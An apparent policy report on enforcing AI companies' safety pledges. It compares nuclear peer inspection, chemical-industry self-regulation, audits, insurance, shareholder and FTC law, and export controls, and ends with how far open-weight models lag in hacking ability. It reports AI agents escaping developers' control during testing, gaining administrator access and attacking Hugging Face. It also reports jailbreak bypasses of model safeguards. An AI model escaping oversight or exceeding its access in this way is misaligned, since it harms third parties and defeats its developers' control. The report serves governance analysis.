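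The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. Because the utilities own the insurer, they share the cost of one another's accidents.

The NRC backs these private pressures with its power to close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why that power mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's pressure had more effect. It sent the utility a scathing assessment the following January, which helped force out the two top executives soon afterwards.

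### Did the institute make plants safer?

Nuclear plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. According to government figures, reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

Other changes could explain much of this. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and put more inspectors at plants. Operators gained experience, and some poorly performing reactors closed. Output rose fastest in the 1990s, well after INPO's founding, as states began to open electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10% after deregulation and consolidation. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers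 can't compare its members with similar American plants outside it.

INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. On balance, INPO probably made plants safer, because cases such as Peach Bottom show how its criticism could change a company's management. But the evidence supports peer inspection combined with a strong regulator, and there is little evidence of how peer inspection would work alone.

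AI companies would find INPO's inspections difficult to copy. In INPO's early years, utilities were mostly local monopolies, so an inspector from another utility rarely worked for a competitor. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would see plans for a competing product, which would also raise antitrust problems. Professional inspectors would suit AI better than employees of rival companies. The meeting of chief executives would be much easier to copy, provided the ratings covered safeguards and left out product plans.

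### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Nuclear utilities fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their credit. But a utility cannot hire a more lenient inspector, because members all pay dues to INPO, which chooses who visits each plant. AI evaluators are in a weaker position because a developer can usually decide which of them to invite.

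Developers' control over access gives them influence over evaluators even without payment. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

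An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that such pressure matters. Each factory normally hired and paid its own pollution auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes what happened when a randomly chosen group of factories was instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that a second team might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The economists changed several rules at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

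AI evaluators could adopt the same rules, but repeating a measurement is harder when the product changes every few weeks. A developer would need to keep the tested version available so that a second evaluator could repeat the work. Few people can test a model for biological weapons uplift, so random assignment would sometimes pick someone without the right skills unless evaluators were first grouped by specialty.

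The table compares four arrangements.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Members, through dues | INPO | The plant and the NRC; fellow chief executives see ratings |
| METR's voluntary evaluations | Mostly donors | METR and the developer agree | The public, within the terms of access |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Not specified; the developer engages the evaluator | The developer, from qualified evaluators | The public, except confidential details |
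| California's November 2026 recommendations | The developer | Possibly the state | State regulators, without redactions |

INPO has fought to keep its reports secret because it believes that staff speak more openly when their words won't appear in a newspaper. A public interest group sued for copies that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them. The secrecy did less harm because a regulator could still read the reports and act on them. If an AI evaluator reports only to the company, there may be nobody outside the company who can act on the findings.

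*SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Anthropic's proposal for outside review in detail. A developer would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company, give it the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and answer its reasonable questions. In a published review, the evaluator would state whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. It would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but could generally publish other concerns, including any about how the company had treated it.

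This would be a large improvement on a private report, but the developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient. Readers might notice if the developer changed evaluators after a critical review, particularly if the law required it to publish its reasons. Assigning evaluators at random, or having the state assign them, would address the problem more reliably.

### Laws that create auditors

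California enacted two laws in 2026 that build an AI auditing profession. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 establishes a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess models for safety and risk.

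Under the version of SB 813 that went before the Assembly committee in July, a seven-member commission would write a minimum standard, based on what state law requires, and an advanced standard for models that go well beyond it. Two members would come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would include an academic, a workers' representative and the attorney general or a delegate. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor records. A company would not become liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

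These audits of compliance with state law might also check whether a company kept its own promises, because California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. The July text is ambiguous because it refers to audits of an AI "system or model" and doesn't mention the company. A company with a vague framework would also pass easily. For example, an auditor couldn't fault xAI for ignoring a capability threshold that its framework doesn't contain.

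Neither the registry nor a set of standards guarantees that developers will hire an auditor. The committee noted in July that California had never enacted a general requirement for independent AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom then convened four experts to advise on stronger rules. By September, the state was considering whether to require developers to embed independent evaluators, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

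The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released in November, would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. Officials would consider choosing each company's auditor. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would have to give regulators their findings without redactions. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days now.

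A proposed state surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors could work against the other proposals. The money would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, a thorough audit would incur a larger surcharge than a superficial one, giving companies another reason to ask for less thorough audits. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise money without that effect.

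The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature could not take them up before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but he did not mention auditors in the statement quoted by Jefferson Public Radio.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Auditors will need agreed methods before then, and California's may not be ready for a long time. Under the July version of SB 813, the state had until 1 July 2027 just to establish the commission that would write those methods.

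## Penalties and rewards that hold companies to a pledge

An auditor's report that a company has broken its promise may change little unless the company stands to lose something. For more than a decade, the American chemical industry had a pledge with almost no penalties. During that time, its factories had to report their toxic releases, so economists could measure whether the pledge worked.

### Responsible Care

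The chemical industry's trade association launched a pledge called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. One code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

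Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

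King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemical releases by toxicity and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below their estimate for a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than others in the same industry were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Economists call this adverse selection and expect it when nobody checks whether members comply. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

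Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution, but much less reason to think it made the pollution worse. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had little to do with the pledge.

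Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They relied on the fact that a firm enrols all its plants at once. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a firm to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to the Louisiana plant's pollution. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme comes closer to a controlled experiment.

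Their sample covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled roughly four years of that decline. The figure depends on the sample and method. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7–9% in only some of their calculations.

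In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while other people bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

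### What changed after outside certification

From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems. The first audits were due by the end of 2007, and certificates had to be renewed every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change and found, in preliminary results, no statistically significant effect on emissions.

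*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. However, it cited the emissions study as evidence that members had cut pollution more after certification, which contradicts the December 2013 draft. The effect on pollution is therefore unsettled.

Certification may have achieved little because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, and the programme still set no limit on how much a company could release. Much of the pledge had also become law. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Certifying those activities mostly confirmed that companies were obeying the law.

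King later concluded that successful schemes discipline their members with outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He adds in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that they tend to use impartial checks and give members a forum for changing the rules.

### What the chemical industry can show about AI

The chemical industry's record doesn't show how much a penalty would improve an AI company's safeguards. Factories release measurable amounts of pollution every day, while a catastrophic misuse of AI might happen once or never. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical firms, so each has a larger stake in the industry's reputation and more reason to keep a pledge without being forced. King and Lenox also warned that Responsible Care was a single case.

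The most useful lesson is probably that companies have more reason to prevent accidents, which hurt the company itself, than pollution, which mostly hurts others. An AI agent that escapes during a test is like an explosion, since the developer suffers embarrassment, lawsuits and lost working time. A stranger using a model to attack a hospital is more like pollution, because the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Companies will likely work harder to prevent runaway agents than misuse by strangers, unless something else makes misuse hurt them too.

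### Pressure without a regulator

Several groups can penalize an AI company that breaks a safety pledge. The last column of the table covers only publicly known cases.

| Pressure | Trigger | Who acts | Likely loss | Used over an AI safety pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Breaking an industry body's rules | Other members | The body's good name and shared information | No known case |
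| Customer contracts | Breaking a clause on safeguards or incidents | The customer | One customer's payments, and perhaps damages | No known case |
| Government purchasing | Losing an authorisation | The purchasing agency | All sales that require the authorisation | Proposed |
| Insurance | Conduct or products the insurer won't cover | The insurer | Higher premiums, or claims the company must pay itself | General AI exclusions exist; none known to follow a broken pledge |
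| Investors | A false statement that matters to the share price | Shareholders or the SEC | Possibly billions of dollars | No known case |
| Staff | Learning that the company has broken its word | Employees | Scarce researchers, or secrets the company wanted to keep | Yes, through resignations and public warnings |

Expulsion is a weak threat because an AI company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling to the public, unlike a firm expelled from FINRA. Competition law also limits how far rivals can punish one another, as King and Lenox noted about the chemical association.

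A contract can make a vague pledge precise. A bank could require its AI supplier to keep a particular safeguard, report serious incidents within three days and accept cancellation if it does neither. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. But usually only the bank could enforce such a clause, and it would recover its own losses, not those of someone attacked with the model's help.

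The government is the customer best placed to demand protection for the public. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND, examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. One of its proposals would let federal agencies buy AI only from developers that meet security standards. Those developers would gain access to federal business, and the government could suspend their authorisation if they stopped complying.

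Mitch and colleagues rated the likelihood that companies would comply under the federal purchasing plan as medium. They rated it high for standards set by law and medium-low for an industry-run certificate, which gives companies the weakest reason to join of the three. A company can avoid the purchasing rules by giving up government sales if the rules cost more than the contracts are worth, and the government may be reluctant to suspend a supplier whose model it needs.

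Insurance encourages a company to be careful only if the price or terms depend on how careful it is. Since January 2026, standard policy wording that many American insurers use has included optional exclusions for generative AI. A blanket exclusion leaves careful and careless businesses equally uninsured, so it doesn't reward better safeguards. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer can reward them because it sees the results of plant inspections. AI insurers would need similar evidence, and they have few past catastrophes on which to base premiums. Even good insurance would cover only part of the problem, because a pandemic could cause more damage than any AI company could pay for.

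### What shareholders can enforce

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its safety statements new legal weight. A listed American company must regularly report publicly on its business and main risks, and investors can sue it if it misleads them. Google, Meta and Microsoft have had these duties for years, but safety promises are a larger part of Anthropic's business and reputation, so a false one is more likely to matter to its investors.

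The law is especially strict about false statements in a prospectus. If Anthropic's prospectus misstated something important, people who bought shares in the offering could sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If the shares fell 5% below the offering price because a safety claim turned out to be false, the buyers of Anthropic's $81 billion of shares would lose about $4 billion.

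Investors can sue only over their own losses. If Anthropic secretly weakened a biology filter and its profits rose, shareholders would have no loss to sue over unless the change became public and the share price fell. Courts also usually reject claims over general statements such as "safety is our priority". Securities law therefore gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards truthfully but vaguely.

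### Staff as enforcers

Employees can notice a broken promise long before a customer or investor does. They can resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, or tell a regulator or journalist. Losing several researchers at once can delay a model.

Staff pressure can work against caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had the formal power to restrain the company, but it couldn't uphold the dismissal against so much staff opposition. Employees who hold shares may lose a lot of money if a release is delayed.

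Companies can also make it expensive for employees to speak out. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. In November 2026 California accused OpenAI of discouraging staff from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

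California already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of its AI safety law. The experts who advised Governor Newsom want to extend this protection to contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reports. This would matter because contractors do much of the testing on AI models, and former employees have the most freedom to speak. Connecticut has also passed rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

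### When a broken promise becomes deception

Public pledges such as the White House accord are usually not contracts, so an ordinary citizen can't sue a company just for breaking one. But a pledge is also a statement about a product, and consumer protection law prohibits misleading statements.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, the FTC must identify a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. If an AI company advertised that it monitored every test of its agents while knowing that it monitored only half, the FTC could challenge the claim even if no law required the monitoring.

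The FTC has long enforced companies' voluntary privacy promises. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it, and in 2012 it finalised an order that required the company to change its practices but imposed no fine. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The first case against a company often produces only an order, and large penalties follow if the company violates it.

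This approach fits weapons safeguards less well than privacy. A person who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how well it refuses questions about nerve agents, so the FTC could struggle to show that a false claim about those refusals affected the person's decisions. The agency could instead argue that the company's conduct was unfair. It would then have to show that the conduct caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by its benefits.

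A company can also change its promise before breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause and published the new policy. The FTC would find it hard to call an openly announced change deceptive. It would have a much stronger case if a company kept an old promise on its website after abandoning it internally.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The agency had not said whether it had found any violations, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

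By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and demanded records about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. Investigators can compare the marketing material with the internal records to check whether the companies told the public anything their own staff knew was untrue.

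Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents to carry out a cybersecurity test and the agents hack someone. That rule would be broader than the ban on deception because it would apply even to developers that had made no promises. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the FTC reportedly intended to send demands to other AI companies later.

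### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state wants a court to order safer testing and impose financial penalties.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and that the company admitted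 to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

A second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. The state argues that the company endangered the public and interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting organisations and services. If a court accepted this, companies couldn't protect themselves by making fewer promises. But a nuisance case requires harm or a serious danger to the public, while a false statement can be illegal before anyone gets hurt.

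OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and said it would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that Bonta's office had been examining Anthropic too. But failures at other companies don't show that OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true.

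The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted 80 escapes, OpenAI would face at most $200,000, a trivial amount for the company, but if it counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The case could also discourage openness, because California relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In September OpenAI had adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it wasn't sure they were significant. Other companies may disclose less if they see a rival sued partly on the basis of its own disclosures. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report incidents and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

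### Laws that bind companies to their frameworks

Some recent laws turn a safety framework from a voluntary statement into a legal obligation. The table compares the rules for the largest developers.

| Law | Main duty | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
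| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; the code describes one way to do so | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Their frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law also bans false statements about these risks unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general doesn't have to show that such a statement influenced a consumer, a requirement that is a major obstacle in ordinary deception cases.

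SB 53 lets a company choose much of what it promises and later weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore stops a company from secretly breaking its current promise but not from openly replacing it with a weaker one. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to set minimum safeguards themselves or let a regulator reject inadequate frameworks.

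Companies can choose whether to sign the European code of practice, but one that refuses must show by other means that it meets the legal duties behind the code. The code requires safety frameworks that cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the underlying law, though breaking the code isn't an offence in itself.

The size of the penalty matters because enforcement is uncertain. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $50 million by quietly loosening a filter, with a 10% chance of being caught. A $1 million fine makes the expected penalty only $100,000, so cheating would still be profitable. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, for an expected penalty of $60 million, which is more than the company would gain. A real company would also worry about its reputation, and regulators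 rarely impose the maximum. But the American fines alone are too small to deter a large developer from a profitable violation, unless a court counts many violations.

### The June 2026 export-control action

The US government imposed a much larger burden on Anthropic without using any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

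Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method reportedly let users use the model to find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026) reports that the company complied with the order while disputing the government's reasons for it.

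On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted 18 days, whereas California took four months after the Hugging Face attack to file its lawsuit, and a judgment could take years.

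The best argument for such an order is its speed. If anyone with an account could have used Fable 5 to break into well-defended systems, every day of delay would have exposed more victims. A lawsuit would have been far too slow, and the new federal testing scheme was voluntary.

However, the order was poorly matched to the danger. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have been repairing its filters. Vetted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the suspension. If the danger was a flaw in the safeguards, temporarily halting the affected cyber functions for all unvetted users would have addressed it more directly.

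The legal basis was new as well. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq describes it as novel both to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so a company has few ways to challenge a mistake quickly.

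The action probably made other developers more cautious. On the day of the partial exemption, another AI company announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. But nobody had published a standard for how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be, so developers couldn't know how to avoid suspension. Fear of an unpredictable order might lead them to improve their safeguards, but it might also lead them to hide known weaknesses or cultivate friends in government. A company could also exaggerate a flaw in a competitor's product to get it withdrawn.

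A fairer emergency power could be almost as fast. Officials could immediately suspend a function they consider dangerous, give the company written reasons within two days, and have independent experts test the claim within a week. The suspension would expire unless the experts confirmed the danger. The shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended would apply more narrowly than the June order, only when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

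### Which pressures depend on law

Customers and staff can punish a company without a regulator, and insurers could too if they priced safety separately. Their pressure works best against failures that hurt the company or its customers, and much less well against misuse that harms strangers. Some employees act on strangers' behalf, but resignations alone can't hold a company to a pledge if it can replace the people who leave.

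Investors and consumer protection agencies can take action against a company under laws that long predate frontier AI. These laws mainly punish misleading people, so they are most useful when the company's promises are specific and someone can obtain its records. A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones. Making vaguer promises is often cheaper, so general laws against deception can't replace minimum safeguards.

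Companies gain the least from keeping restrictions on weapons and hacking, so these restrictions depend most on law. Without specifying every filter, the law could require developers to meet an independent standard, set fines in proportion to revenue, and make certification a condition of sale. The threat of expulsion from an industry body would then be a serious deterrent, because an expelled company would also lose access to the market.

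## Companies that stay outside the arrangement

Fines, audits and the threat of expulsion restrain only companies that a regulator or an industry body has authority over. Criminals who can't get an exploit from Claude or ChatGPT will look for another model, so the effectiveness of every restriction also depends on developers that never agreed to it.

### How a restricted capability reaches the public

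A rival can build an equally capable model and sell it with weaker limits. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 claimed that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos at finding software flaws, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, although no outsider had verified the claim. If the rival keeps its model on its own servers, it can still tighten the filters later, or a government can order it to take the model offline.

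Nobody can do either once a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

Outsiders can also steal or imitate a restricted model. A thief who copies the weights gets the full capability without the developer's classifiers. A competitor can instead train another model to imitate many of the restricted model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation mostly transfers abilities that appear in those answers, so a filter that blocks exploits also makes the ability to write them harder to copy. Vetted access weakens this protection a little, because vetted customers receive answers that are blocked for everyone else.

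The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is further behind in writing exploits than in general ability. At release, it was only about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave it 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since a model developed without distillation could also be weak at writing exploits.

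### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched the open one's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

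How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies a lot by model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, and that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. These figures compare the models only with closed models that the public could use, so a company with a stronger private model was further ahead. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

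AISI measured the lag in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others requiring more than ten years of experience. It also tested them on simulated networks, including the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had already completed. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

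In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 months at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months at release |
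| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the differences. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, while CAISI found it eight months behind overall. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, uses private tests to argue that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working estimate of the lag in hacking, but a new model could easily fall outside that range.

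### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and compared it with Mythos 5. CNA reported the results, which nobody had independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai gave for Mythos 5. It was clearly weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

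Later tests support the more modest claim that GLM-5.3 resembles Anthropic's older restricted model, Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag on this test was shorter than Lee and Barry's figure of six to seven months. Their index is a better guide to overall hacking ability because it combines several tests.

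An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people distrust open weights. But CAISI and AISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits.

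The best closed models have improved since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a configuration error made the attack easier than intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one should match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027.

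### What a delay buys

A restriction on hacking is useful if defenders repair their software before attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every two months. 25% of the flaws would be left after four months and about 9% after seven. An attacker who gets the capability after seven months would therefore find about a third as many usable flaws as one who gets it after four.

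The benefit shrinks if defenders patch slowly or can't use the restricted model. In the table, maintainers without access fix none of their flaws, and those flaws make up half the total.

| Who has access | Time to fix half of their flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All maintainers | 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| All maintainers | 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| Maintainers of half the flaws | 2 months | 63% | 54% |
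| Maintainers of half the flaws | 4 months | 75% | 65% |

If only some defenders have access, more than half the flaws remain after seven months even with fast patching, so admitting more defenders can help more than extending the delay. When every maintainer has access, a given delay removes fewer flaws if patching is slow, but extending the delay helps more. Extending it from four months to seven removes another 20 percentage points of flaws with slow patching, compared with 16 points with fast patching.

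Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders useful time. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a study of 13 large firms with early access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, to which Anthropic doesn't give access. The increase was about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is more credible because those 26 firms are more like the 13, though Anthropic chose which firms got access.

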